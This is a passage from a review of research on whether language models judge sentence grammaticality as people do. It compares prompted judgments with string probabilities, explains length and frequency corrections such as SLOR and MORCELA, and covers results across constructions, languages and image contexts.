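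Leivada and colleagues go further and argue that grammaticality is not a matter of degree, so deciding whether a sentence breaks a rule should not require a comparison. They also argue that a model that needs one already differs from people. But linguists often ask people to compare sentences, and the 2013 study of the journal contrasts relied on forced choice for its best estimate. Researchers could remove the double standard by having people choose between the sentences in the same pairs.

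Defenders of measuring probabilities reply that people's answers are also an indirect measure of what they know. Hu and Frank point out that researchers have to infer ability from performance on some task, whether they are studying a person or a model. Judging a sentence may be easy for an adult and hard for a small base model for reasons unrelated to grammar, in which case asking both the same question would exaggerate the difference in their grammatical knowledge. In their 2025 paper on string probability, Hu and colleagues argue that a fair test must suit how people and models each work. They compare using an unsuitable test to judging a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube.

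This argument is a good defense of probabilities as evidence of what a model has learned, but it gives weaker support to the claim that models are "human-like", because fitting the test to each group can also hide a real difference. If a model's probabilities favor the good sentence in every pair but it cannot correctly classify either one as grammatical or ungrammatical when asked, it differs from most adult speakers in a way that measuring probabilities will miss. Probabilities also don't give direct access to a grammar, as GPT-2's preference for a single moon showed.

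### Do a model's answers reflect its own probabilities?

Linguists distinguish people's competence, their knowledge of a language, from their performance, which can suffer when they are tired or distracted. Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities could correspond to its competence and its answers to its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that a model's errors reflect its competence, because extra time or resources would not help it correct them. Hu and Levy's proposal also fits poorly with the larger models whose answers are more accurate than their probabilities, because performance should not exceed the competence behind it. Either the probabilities measure competence imperfectly or the answers depend on something else.

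Song and colleagues tested whether a model's answers match its own probabilities. They asked about each pair of sentences in eight ways, including "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?" Asking the model and measuring its probabilities were both fairly accurate, but the two methods often failed on different pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.25, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If each method were right on 85% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 74.5% of pairs. A kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to about 81%.

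Models trained on similar text tend to have similar preferences, so a model's answers could correlate with its probabilities even if it had no access to them. Song and colleagues therefore checked whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted a very similar model's probabilities. Their best test used the OLMo family, which includes models trained on the same data in a different order. They focused on 294 pairs, leaving out those that nearly every model answered the same way. An OLMo model's answers had an average correlation of 0.13 with its own probabilities and 0.14 with those of other OLMo models, a difference that was not significant. In word prediction, too, they found no advantage for a model's own probabilities.

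Binder and colleagues had reported a more positive result in *Looking Inward* (2024). They found that a model trained to predict its own behavior predicted that behavior better than another model trained on the same facts. But the models often failed when the behavior involved a long response, and they did not clearly improve on other tests of self-knowledge. Song and colleagues gave their models no such training. They also acknowledge that they cannot rule out introspection in larger commercial models, which they did not test.

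When linguists ask people for judgments, they assume that the answers draw on the same knowledge people use to speak and understand. Song and colleagues found little support for this assumption in models. A model might answer correctly because it has learned facts about English grammar from textbooks. Pasternak's explanation is that asking for a judgment tests how a model interprets a sentence it receives, while measuring probabilities tests what it would produce. On that view, the two methods are a little like tests of comprehension and production in people, and neither is the true measure of what the model knows. No experiment has yet decided between these explanations.

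A third method is to train a classifier on a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to predicting the next token. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on 50,000 published sentences and copies they had damaged by inserting, deleting or reordering words. It separated good from bad sentences on three English benchmarks better than string probability did, including when the sentences were not in pairs. It was worse than string probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that it was detecting something closer to grammaticality. The hidden states of the six base models therefore contained information about grammar, but the study does not show that the models use that information when they write sentences or answer questions.

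### When researchers cannot see the probabilities

Researchers can only ask many commercial models for their judgments, because most companies do not provide the token probabilities needed for measurement. OpenAI stopped providing them for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Hu and Levy had already excluded ChatGPT and GPT-4 because their probabilities were unavailable. Hu and Frank tested only open models, as did Song and colleagues.

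Researchers can still estimate how likely a model is to give a particular answer by asking the same question many times, as Qiu and colleagues did with 50 sessions per item. This method does not work for estimating the probability of a sentence, because even a short sentence can have a probability below one in a trillion, and a model might not produce it in any practical number of attempts.

Results for the leading commercial models therefore come almost entirely from asking them for judgments, while comparisons of the two methods come from open models. Instruction training lowered Llama-3's score in Ide and colleagues' simplest test, and Wang and colleagues used only base models to avoid the effect of instruction training on the probabilities. A finding about the probabilities of an open base model may not hold for a commercial chat model.

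### Which method answers which question?

To find out whether a model has learned a grammatical contrast from text, researchers should compare the probabilities it assigns to the sentences in closely matched pairs, preferably using a base model. Asking a small base model for its judgment mostly tests whether it can process the question. If the sentences are unusual in style, researchers should check a poor probability result with a second test, such as a forced choice given to a model large enough to handle it.

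Someone who wants to use a chat model to screen example sentences, or to stand in for human participants, will rely on its answers. Asking for its judgments is therefore the right test, even if its probabilities would give a better result.

To find out whether models judge sentences as people do, researchers need to give both the same kind of choice. They can ask both for yes/no answers about the same sentences, or ask both to choose between the sentences in the same pairs. They can also compare people's choices with a model's probabilities, but this shows only which sentence people choose and which one the model assigns a higher probability.

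## Can a sentence's probability stand in for its acceptability?

Comparing probabilities within a minimal pair shows only which of the two sentences is more probable under the model. People can also rate how good a single sentence sounds. To compare models with people on that task without asking the models a question, researchers need a score based on one sentence's probability that rises and falls with human ratings. Linguists have doubted since 1957 that probability could provide such a score.

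In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), which Hu and colleagues quote in their 2025 paper on string probability, Noam Chomsky predicted that ranking word sequences of a given length by how well they fit the statistics of English would leave "both grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list". He meant his sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to show that a sentence can be grammatical but very improbable. *Construct a Sentence with Multiple Specified Words* (2022) describes a later reply by Fernando Pereira, who in 2000 trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text. The model gave Chomsky's sentence a much higher probability than ungrammatical strings of the same five words.

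Pereira's result does not contradict Chomsky's prediction. Pereira compared strings that contained the same words, so neither length nor rare vocabulary could affect the outcome. Chomsky's list would contain every sequence of a given length, so an ungrammatical string of common words could easily rank above a grammatical one such as "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously."

Probability is also a different kind of number from a rating. *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (Lau, Clark and Lappin, 2016) points out that a sentence's probability is the chance that a randomly selected sentence will be that one. The probabilities of all possible sentences must add up to 1, so each is tiny. People gave one sentence from the British National Corpus an average acceptability rating of 3.69 out of 4, yet it occurs only once among the corpus's nearly 5 million sentences.

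### The search for a cut-off

A low probability does not necessarily mean that a sentence is ungrammatical. As Lau and colleagues point out, no fixed cut-off on raw probability can separate all the grammatical sentences of a language from the ungrammatical ones. If the cut-off is 0.01, at most 100 sentences can reach it, because the probabilities of 101 such sentences would add up to more than 1. A cut-off of one in a trillion leaves room for a trillion sentences, but English has infinitely many grammatical ones.

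The argument does not rule out a cut-off that works for a particular set of short test sentences. Leivada and colleagues looked for one in 2024, using the surprisals from the minimal-pair reanalysis of the Dentella sentences. They added up the surprisals of each sentence's tokens and chose the cut-off that classified the most sentences correctly. It classified 60% correctly with davinci-002 and 58% with davinci-003, close to the two models' accuracy when asked for their judgments. They repeated the test with the 13 base models from Hu and Frank's study, on both the Dentella and BLiMP sentences. The best cut-offs classified between 55% and 61% correctly.

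Even these figures are a little too high, because the researchers chose each cut-off after seeing which sentences were good. With 160 sentences, half of them good, a score unrelated to grammar would average about 55% with the best cut-off chosen this way. With the 1,300 BLiMP sentences it would average only about 52%, so the results there are more clearly above chance.

Leivada and colleagues conclude that if no cut-off works, it is unclear whether probabilities reflect grammatical knowledge at all.

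### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues reply that probabilities can reflect grammar even if no cut-off exists. They treat the probability of a string as the result of two things, what somebody wanted to say and whether they said it correctly:

P(s) = Σₘ Σ_g P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here s is the string and m is a message that somebody might want to express. The value of g is 1 if they follow the grammar and 0 if they make an error. The terms are easiest to read from right to left:

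- P(m) is the probability that somebody wants to express this message.
- P(g | m) is the probability that they express it correctly (g = 1) or incorrectly (g = 0).
- P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is this particular string.

The two sums cover every way the string could have come about, across all messages and both correct and faulty attempts.

To simplify, the researchers assume that each message has exactly one correct string and that each grammatical string correctly expresses exactly one message. English speakers can describe the same event with *Sam gave presents to the children* or *Sam gave the children presents*, so the framework counts the choice of structure as part of the message. They also assume that errors are rare, with a probability of about ε for any message, and usually produce something close to the intended string. If a speaker could make K different errors,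 each one has a probability of about ε/K.

For a grammatical string s, almost all of the probability comes from people who meant its message and expressed it correctly. An ungrammatical string s′ can arise only through an error. If it is one error away from s, and people who produce it almost always meant the same message m, then:

P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m) ≈ P(m)

P(s′) ≈ (ε/K) × P(m)

Dividing the first line by the second gives P(s)/P(s′) ≈ K/ε. The message term cancels, so the ratio depends only on how likely the error is. This is the argument for comparing sentences in minimal pairs.

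In the moon example, the messages differ in probability, so they do not cancel. The numbers below are based on invented probabilities: 1 in 1,000 for a particular error, 1 in a million for a message about one moon emerging, and 1 in 10 billion for a message about several moons.

| String | How it usually arises | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| *The moon emerges* | One moon, no error | 1 in 1 million |
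| *\*The moon emerge* | One moon, one error | 1 in 1 billion |
| *The moons emerge* | Several moons, no error | 1 in 10 billion |

The ungrammatical string is ten times as probable as *The moons emerge* because its message is 10,000 times as probable, while the error lowers its probability by a factor of only 1,000. It is 1,000 times less probable than *The moon emerges*, which has the same message, so this comparison reveals the error.

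In more ordinary sentences, too, an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one because its message is more likely. *Cordelia went to the store herself* is grammatical and *\*He went to the store herself* is not, but people talk about some man or other far more often than about anyone called Cordelia. A model that assigns the second sentence a higher probability may therefore still penalize the error.

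### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this framework and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used the base models GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English, and a Chinese GPT-2 and a Chinese version of the smaller Llama-3-8B for Chinese.

The first prediction is that the probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair will rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message. If probability depended only on grammaticality, every ungrammatical sentence would instead have a probability close to zero. The correlation should also weaken when the two sentences differ more in meaning. The researchers estimated this difference by using another model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measuring the distance between the two lists. They found a strong correlation in both languages,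 and it generally weakened as the distance grew.

This test is fairly easy to pass. Paired sentences have similar lengths and share most of their words, so a program that only multiplied word frequencies would also produce a correlation. That correlation would probably also be weaker for less similar pairs, since they tend to share fewer words.

The second prediction is that, across minimal pairs, the difference in log probability between the two sentences correlates with the difference in how acceptable people find them. This assumes that a sentence's acceptability depends on how plausible its message is and how bad its errors are. The two sentences in a pair have the same message, so their difference in acceptability should depend only on the error, as their difference in log probability does. The prediction also relies on some errors being rarer than others, and on people finding the rarer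 ones worse. If every error were equally likely, every pair would have the same difference in log probability, so there could be no correlation.

For English, the researchers used 1,883 pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry* that people had rated on a 7-point scale. For Chinese, they used 213 pairs from a syntax textbook. They left out the pairs whose sentences differed most, such as one that paired a sentence about bruised apples with *\*The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence*. In both languages, larger differences in probability correlated with larger differences in ratings.

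The correlation should again have been weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning. It was in English, but not clearly in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in how much their meanings differed, that Chinese ratings may depend on somewhat different factors, or that the program for measuring meaning worked less well in Chinese. The small sample alone may explain the Chinese result. The researchers divided the pairs into ten groups by difference in meaning, which left about 20 Chinese pairs or fewer in each group, and a correlation calculated from so few pairs is very imprecise.

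The third prediction is that a probability cut-off may poorly separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones when the two are pooled. A grammatical string is more probable than an ungrammatical one only if the ungrammatical string's message is not too much more likely than its own. With the invented numbers above, the grammatical string is less probable whenever the other message is more than 1,000 times as likely, and messages easily differ by that much.

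Hu and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well scores separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical string will score higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. They tested raw log probability and four adjusted scores on English sentences, and no AUC was above 0.75. If both groups of scores followed normal curves of equal width, the best cut-off at an AUC of 0.75 would classify about 68% of strings correctly. Comparing sentences within pairs gave the right answer about 80% of the time.

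Poor separation agrees with the prediction, but a model that had learned no grammar would also separate the strings poorly. The paper predicts only "potentially poor" separation, which almost any result would fit. Its derivation is more useful as an answer to Leivada and colleagues, because it shows that the lack of a cut-off is not evidence that a model has failed to learn grammar. Evidence that it has learned grammar has to come from elsewhere, such as comparisons within pairs or classifiers trained on the model's hidden states.

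Hu and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models almost always write grammatical sentences but assign such similar probabilities to grammatical and ungrammatical ones. Their framework suggests an explanation. If people make errors 1% of the time, a good model of their language will write grammatical sentences 99% of the time. The remaining 1% of probability is spread over a huge number of ungrammatical strings, but some of these, like *\*The moon emerge*, are still more probable than a grammatical sentence with an unusual message.

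### Correcting for length and word frequency

To score single sentences, researchers try to remove the influences on probability that have little to do with acceptability. Two of these, sentence length and word rarity, are easy to measure. *I saw a yak* is about as acceptable as *I saw a cat*, but a model normally assigns it a lower probability because people write about yaks less often.

The usual correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR. Adam Pauls and Dan Klein introduced it in 2012 for another task, and Lau and colleagues adopted it for predicting acceptability:

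SLOR(s) = [log Pₘ(s) − log Pᵤ(s)] / |s|

Pₘ(s) is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. Pᵤ(s) is the sentence's unigram probability, which is the product of its words' frequencies. |s| is the sentence's length in words or tokens.

Here is an example with invented numbers and base-10 logarithms. Suppose that *I* and *a* each make up one word in 100, *saw* one in 10,000, *cat* one in 100,000 and *yak* one in 100 million. The log frequencies for *I saw a cat* are −2, −4, −2 and −5, which add up to −13. For *I saw a yak* they add up to −16. If the model assigns the two sentences log probabilities of −9 and −12, then:

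SLOR(*I saw a cat*) = [−9 − (−13)] / 4 = 1

SLOR(*I saw a yak*) = [−12 − (−16)] / 4 = 1

The model assigns the first sentence 1,000 times the probability of the second, but they have the same SLOR. Suppose that the ungrammatical *\*I saw cat a* has a log probability of −11. Raw probability ranks it above *I saw a yak*, because it is ten times as probable. But its SLOR is only [−11 − (−13)] / 4 = 0.5, lower than that of both grammatical sentences.

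Hu and colleagues show that SLOR measures how much the preceding words help to predict each new one, averaged over the sentence. In the example, a SLOR of 1 means that a typical word is ten times as likely after the preceding words as it is overall. The preceding words tend to help less in an ungrammatical sentence, at least near the error.

Correcting for length and frequency together can work much better than correcting for either alone. Lau and colleagues tested this with a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model, trained on about 100 million words. They used original and machine-translated sentences from the British National Corpus. Qiu and colleagues later gave most of these sentences to ChatGPT. The table gives the correlation of each score with people's average ratings, both for these sentences and for a similar set from English Wikipedia.

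| Score | British National Corpus | English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log probability | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Divided by length | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Corrected for word frequency | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Corrected for both (SLOR) | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Correcting only for frequency made the results slightly worse on one set and clearly worse on the other, probably because the difference between the two log probabilities usually grows with each word that the context helps to predict. Unless that difference is divided by length, long sentences score well simply because they are long.

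A mathematical argument by Hu and colleagues suggests when subtracting a correction should improve the separation between good and bad strings. The result varies less than the original log probability if

σ_Y < 2ρσ_X

where σ_X is the standard deviation of the log probability, σ_Y is that of the correction, and ρ is the correlation between them. A correction therefore has to follow the log probability fairly closely without varying too much itself. The argument covers only scores that do not divide by length, however. The two best scores in the paper's tests were SLOR and average log probability per token, which both do, and the researchers could not extend the argument to them.

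*Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that SLOR did not perform well with the study's models, and adds two variants that correct for word frequency in other ways.

SLOR also requires each word's frequency in the model's training text, which developers often do not release, so studies have used substitutes. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (Lau, Armendariz and colleagues, 2020) used an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) used English Wikipedia for GPT-2 and for OPT, a family of open models from Meta, while Hu and colleagues used a sample of web text. Word frequencies in these substitutes are probably similar for common words but less so for rare ones like *yak*, for which the correction is largest. Two studies could therefore calculate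 different SLOR scores for the same sentence and model.

### Fitting the corrections to human ratings

SLOR corrects every model by the same amount. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, asked whether this amount is right, and let human ratings determine it instead. Their score, which they call MORCELA, is:

MORCELA(s) = (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

Here p is the sentence's log probability, u is its unigram log probability and ℓ is its length in tokens. The number β sets the size of the frequency correction, and γ adjusts the length correction. If β is 1 and γ is 0, the formula is SLOR.

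The researchers used 1,450 of the *Linguistic Inquiry* sentences, with the 7-point ratings Sprouse and colleagues had collected. They tested models of different sizes, up to 30 billion parameters, from two open families, OPT (2022) and Pythia (2023). For each model, they estimated β and γ from four fifths of the sentences, calculated the correlation with people's ratings on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every sentence had been in the test portion.

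The fitted score predicted ratings better than SLOR for every model. The largest gains in correlation were for the two biggest Pythia models, at 0.17 over SLOR and 0.33 over raw log probability. For Pythia-6.9B, the correlation with ratings was roughly 0.33 for raw log probability, 0.49 for SLOR and 0.66 for the fitted score. A study that used only SLOR would have considerably underestimated how well the model's probabilities can predict ratings.

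Tjuatja and colleagues found that the best value of β was below 1 for every model, so SLOR corrects too much for word frequency. The best value fell from about 0.9 in the smallest Pythia models to 0.65 in the largest, which they attribute to larger models using context better. The name of a chemical compound, for example, is rare in English overall but much less surprising in a scientific article, so a model that uses this context needs less correction for the word's rarity. To test the explanation, they measured how well each Pythia model predicted rare tokens in about 100 million tokens of other text. The models that predicted rare tokens better generally needed a smaller frequency correction, and their scores followed human ratings more closely.

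Fitting the length correction γ alone produced most of the improvement, and fitting β alone produced little or none. The best γ was always positive, which raises the scores of short sentences the most. With a γ of 12, close to the value for the larger Pythia models, a sentence of 6 tokens gains 2 points and a sentence of 12 tokens gains 1.

Tjuatja and colleagues conclude that dividing by length overcorrects. This follows if, as they assume, length hardly affects people's ratings. But if people in this sample happened to rate shorter sentences higher, the regression would also produce a positive γ, even if division had fully removed the effect of length on the model's probabilities. Testing sentences that vary in length but share the same construction could distinguish the two explanations.

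The fitted score also no longer measures only what the model learned from text, because people's ratings helped to set it. Fitting so few numbers to 1,450 sentences leaves little room for overfitting, but anyone studying another language or a different kind of sentence would need new ratings to refit the formula. The researchers expect the exact values to change with larger and more varied data.

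The correlation of 0.751 listed for OPT-350M in the appendix to the 2024 preprint is almost certainly a misprint. It would be the highest of all by a wide margin, but the prediction errors Tjuatja and colleagues list for the same model imply a correlation of about 0.63, in line with the other OPT models.

### How high the correlations have risen

The 2020 study by Lau and colleagues was the first of these in which models came close to agreeing with the group as well as an individual person does. It used 50 sentences from English Wikipedia and four damaged versions of each, made by machine-translating the original into Czech, Spanish, German or French and back. An average of about 16 people rated each sentence from 1 to 4. The best models were BERT and XLNet, and Lappin reports correlations of 0.70 to 0.74 between their scores and the average ratings.

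GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it, while BERT can also use the words that follow. Lau and colleagues calculated BERT's scores by multiplying the probabilities it assigned to each word given all the others. These products do not add up to 1 over all sentences, so they are not true probabilities, and the researchers treat them as a measure of the model's confidence. XLNet can work either way, and it did better when it used the words on both sides.

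The most successful correction in that study was PenLP, which adjusts for length and ignores word frequency:

PenLP(s) = log P(s) / [(5 + |s|) / (5 + 1)]^0.8

PenLP corrects for length less strongly than SLOR. When a sentence grows from 7 words to 19, the number that divides the log probability becomes 2.7 times as large under simple division by length, but only 1.7 times as large under PenLP. This fits the later finding that dividing by length overcorrects, though that finding came from different models and sentences.

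The table shows the main results, with a human comparison in the last column that the studies calculated in two ways. "One person" is the correlation between an individual's ratings and the average of everyone else's. "Half the group" is the correlation between the averages of two random halves of the participants, which is higher because averaging removes much of the individual variation.

| Year and sentences | Model and score | Correlation | Human comparison |
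|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, British National Corpus | Recurrent network, SLOR | 0.53 | 0.67–0.71 (one person) |
| 2016, English Wikipedia | Recurrent network, SLOR | 0.57 | 0.74–0.78 (one person) |
| 2020, English Wikipedia | BERT and XLNet, PenLP | 0.70–0.74 | 0.73–0.75 (one person) |
| 2025, *Linguistic Inquiry* | Pythia-6.9B, fitted score | 0.66 | 0.86 (half the group) |

BERT and XLNet thus predicted the average rating about as well as a typical participant did, which is an easier standard than predicting it as well as another group of people would. The 2025 correlation, 0.66, is lower, but linguists' examples are harder to judge than machine-translated sentences. ChatGPT's 7-point ratings of much the same *Linguistic Inquiry* sentences had reached a correlation of 0.72 in Qiu and colleagues' study. This difference does not show that asking a model for ratings works better than using its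 probabilities, because ChatGPT was also a different and more extensively trained model.

Lau and colleagues took their 2016 results as support for the view that people's knowledge of grammar could be probabilistic. But they acknowledged that their experiments do not exclude a grammar that divides sentences into good and bad, with other mental processes producing the degrees of acceptability in between. In *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*, a reply to critics, Lappin and Lau restate the narrower claim that probabilistic models predict acceptability with an "encouraging degree of accuracy". A correlation of 0.53 accounts for about 28% of the variation in ratings.

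Jang and colleagues' 2026 study allows a more direct comparison because it obtained both probabilities and ratings from the same open models. According to Lappin, scores based on normalised log probabilities had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.79 with people's ratings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability score reached 0.79, compared with 0.84 when the researchers asked the model for ratings. The gap was larger for InternVL3-8B, at 0.72 against 0.88. LLaVA-1.5's ratings had a correlation of only 0.39, but its probabilities did about as well as those of the other models, so asking it only for ratings would have greatly understated how well it could predict people's judgments.

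## Does the match hold across constructions, contexts and languages?

A correlation across a whole set of sentences can hide large differences between constructions. Models and people both do well on subject-verb agreement, and both do badly when a sentence nests one clause inside another inside a third. On some other constructions, only the models go wrong, or people disagree with one another. People's ratings of a sentence also change when it follows other text. Most of the evidence concerns English.

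### Subject-verb agreement

In *The students enrolled in the program submit a final project*, shortened from an example in Lappin's review, the verb *submit* agrees with *students*, although the singular noun *program* is closer. A model can learn from the vast number of agreeing subjects and verbs in English text, where a subject is usually close to its verb.

Of the eight phenomena in Dentella and colleagues' 2023 test, agreement was the only one on which the models rejected ungrammatical sentences more often than chance. They suggest that a model could do this without grasping sentence structure, by matching the verb to a noun that makes sense with it. But that shortcut would not help a model reject *The key to the cabinets are rusty*, because keys and cabinets can both be rusty.

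Older models made agreement errors in some longer sentences. Lappin describes a 2022 experiment in which Lakretz and colleagues tested five versions of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. The models almost always chose *holds* in *The keys that the man holds are for his car*. When *near the cabinet* came between *man* and *holds*, they chose the wrong form more often than the right one. People generally do better than the models on the longer sentences, though the people tested were given instructions and the models were not.

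Models also do well on agreement only after training on enough text. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on captions from Romanian children's videos. The models preferred the correct sentence in 55% of agreement pairs after a million words, barely better than guessing, and in 65% after ten million. RoGPT2, an existing model trained on far more Romanian text, scored 95.5%.

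### A missing verb

The sentence *The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen later* is ungrammatical because it has three subjects but only two verbs. The complete version has *won* after *hired*. Readers often don't notice the missing verb, and those in Langsford and colleagues' 2019 experiment even rated such sentences slightly higher than complete ones.

People judged only 47.1% of the center-embedded sentences in the Dentella test correctly, which Hu and colleagues describe as below chance. Only ten people judged these ten sentences, so it is safer to say that they did no better than guessing. The figure also combines two kinds of error, accepting bad sentences and rejecting good ones. Dentella and colleagues point out that a strict speaker might reject a good sentence containing *the child who the lawnmower had startled* because it uses *who* instead of *whom*.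 Some wrong answers may therefore have nothing to do with center embedding.

The three models that Dentella and colleagues tested also did poorly on center embedding, accepting only about half of the grammatical sentences despite their bias towards "yes". The davinci models had near-perfect scores on minimal pairs for every construction except center embedding.

People and models may fail for different reasons. The usual explanation for people is that they lose track of one of the subjects before its verb arrives. A model can draw on every earlier word in the sentence, so this explanation does not apply to it. Models may fail partly because of length, since the complete sentence has an extra verb, which lowers its probability. In *This is the book that Kim bought it*, the extra word is the error, so the same effect helps the model. Nobody has measured how much of the center-embedding result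 is due to length, and until someone does, the shared failure is weak evidence that models process these sentences as people do.

### Where speakers disagree

Some apparent human errors are differences between speakers. Hu and colleagues found that the people who judged sentences like *The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves* fell into two groups. One group mostly followed the linguists' labels, while the other accepted all the sentences, perhaps because its members use *themselves* for one person. The average acceptance rate describes neither group, so a model that said "yes" to half of the sentences labelled ungrammatical might match the average without resembling any individual speaker.

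Speakers also disagree about the order of adverbs. About 43% accepted sentences like *Gary still perhaps drives to work*, but the davinci models almost always gave a higher probability to the order that linguists prefer. This does not prove that the models follow the rule more strictly than people do, because people judged each sentence alone. Many who accepted *still perhaps* might have preferred *perhaps still* if they had seen both orders.

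For negative polarity items such as *ever*, which need a suitable negative word, the result depends more on the method. The davinci models assigned a higher probability to the good sentence in nearly every pair, but when asked, they did not reject the bad sentences more often than chance. They had apparently learned something about where *ever* can appear that their answers did not reflect.

### Errors that only models make

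The clearest examples come from Turkish. Başar, Padovani and colleagues (2025) wrote or generated 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 16 phenomena in *TurBLiMP*. They had 30 native speakers rate a sample of the sentences from 1 to 7, and compared the probabilities that 13 models assigned to the two sentences in each pair.

The table shows five of the phenomena. The second column gives the number of speakers who rated the good sentences higher on average than the bad ones. The other columns show how often each model gave the good sentence a higher probability. The two Goldfish models were trained only on Turkish, one on 5 megabytes of text and the other on 1,000. BERTurk is a Turkish version of BERT, and EuroLLM is a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters.

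| Phenomenon | Speakers (of 30) | Goldfish, 5 MB | Goldfish, 1,000 MB | BERTurk | EuroLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject agreement | 30 | 44.4% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 93.7% |
| Negative polarity items | 30 | 93.4% | 98.1% | 95.0% | 96.9% |
| Passives | 29 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 81.3% | 99.7% |
| Islands | 26 | 93.7% | 78.0% | 51.2% | 79.3% |
| Ellipsis | 27 | 33.0% | 14.9% | 87.5% | 73.2% |

The smallest Goldfish model's agreement score shows that it had learned little Turkish grammar, yet it was nearly perfect on passives and did very well on negative polarity items. In the test pairs for these two constructions, the bad sentence usually contains an extra word or phrase, such as the Turkish for *ever* in *I ever sang in front of a crowd*. A model can therefore score well just because shorter sentences tend to be more probable. In a follow-up study, Basar and Bisazza (2026) found that surface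 features such as sentence length had limited power to predict models' results on a Turkish benchmark, but could still systematically bias those results.

Islands are parts of a sentence that restrict where question words can go or what they can ask about. In Turkish, a speaker can ask the equivalent of *The worker who brought what to the store was scolded?* but cannot use *why* in the same position. The good sentence is again shorter, which may explain the smallest model's high score. BERTurk did very well on agreement but was close to chance on islands. Most speakers, however, rated the good island sentences higher, although speakers found this contrast less clear than most of the others.

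Ellipsis was the hardest phenomenon for the models overall. Turkish speakers can say, word for word, *jacket Pelin and trousers Cem chose*, meaning that Pelin chose the jacket and Cem the trousers. Both halves must have the same order, so *jacket Pelin and Cem trousers chose* is ungrammatical. Başar and colleagues note that the models did well on another test of word order, so they do not have trouble with word order in general.

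One possible explanation is that the bad sentence ends with a subject, an object and a verb, the usual order in Turkish. A model that had learned the usual order but not the rule about matching halves would prefer the bad sentence. This could explain why the Goldfish model trained on 100 megabytes of text scored 68.0% and the one trained on ten times as much scored 14.9%. The study did not test this explanation.

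Category names can also make comparisons between languages misleading. In Liu and Reiter's English study, it was people who did worst on ellipsis, but those sentences involved different constructions. Binding was the hardest category for all five of their models. It was also relatively hard for RoBERT, a Romanian version of BERT, which scored 86.2% on binding and 97.6% on agreement. But in Turkish, BERTurk scored 99.0% on binding.

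### Sentences after text or pictures

In most acceptability experiments, people rate sentences in isolation. In their 2020 study, Lau and colleagues also had people rate the Wikipedia sentences after a relevant text or an unrelated one. After either kind of text, people rated bad sentences higher and good ones lower than they did in isolation, so the ratings moved towards the middle of the four-point scale.

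According to Lappin, a later analysis showed that chance could not account for this effect, known as compression. Chance might have explained part of it, because a sentence that happens to get an unusually low rating in one condition will probably get a less extreme one in another.

Lau and colleagues proposed two causes. Reading the text may leave people with less attention for the sentence, so they give more cautious ratings. A relevant text may also make a bad sentence easier to understand. The second cause would explain why, compared with unrelated texts, relevant texts raised the ratings of bad sentences more and lowered those of good sentences less.

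Jang and colleagues tested whether pictures have the same effect. They used GPT-5 to make an image for each of their 75 original sentences, and showed people the matching image, an image for another sentence, or no image. People who saw an image had to identify its most prominent object before rating the sentence. Each group of sentences had 20 to 25 participants per condition before exclusions.

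The images barely changed people's ratings. The original sentences averaged 3.54 without an image, 3.54 with a relevant image and 3.53 with an unrelated one. The damaged sentences averaged 1.96, 2.02 and 1.94. The small improvement for damaged sentences after relevant images was statistically significant.

The images affected the models more than they affected people. Ratings from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B moved towards the middle of the scale, much as people's ratings do after they read text, while those from InternVL3-8B spread out. Jang and colleagues suggest that people can easily ignore a picture when they judge a sentence, whereas a model processes everything in its prompt.

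However, the prompts with images also included the question about the image and the model's answer, which the prompts without images lacked. This extra text could have caused some or all of the change. A control with a similar amount of text but no image would separate the two effects. The comparison between text and pictures in people is also indirect, because the two studies used different sentences.

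For each model, the table gives the rank correlation of people's sentence ratings with the model's own ratings and with its average log probability per token.

| Model | Ratings: no image | Relevant image | Unrelated image | Probabilities: no image | Relevant image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | – | – | – |
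| InternVL3-8B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| InternVL3-1B | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

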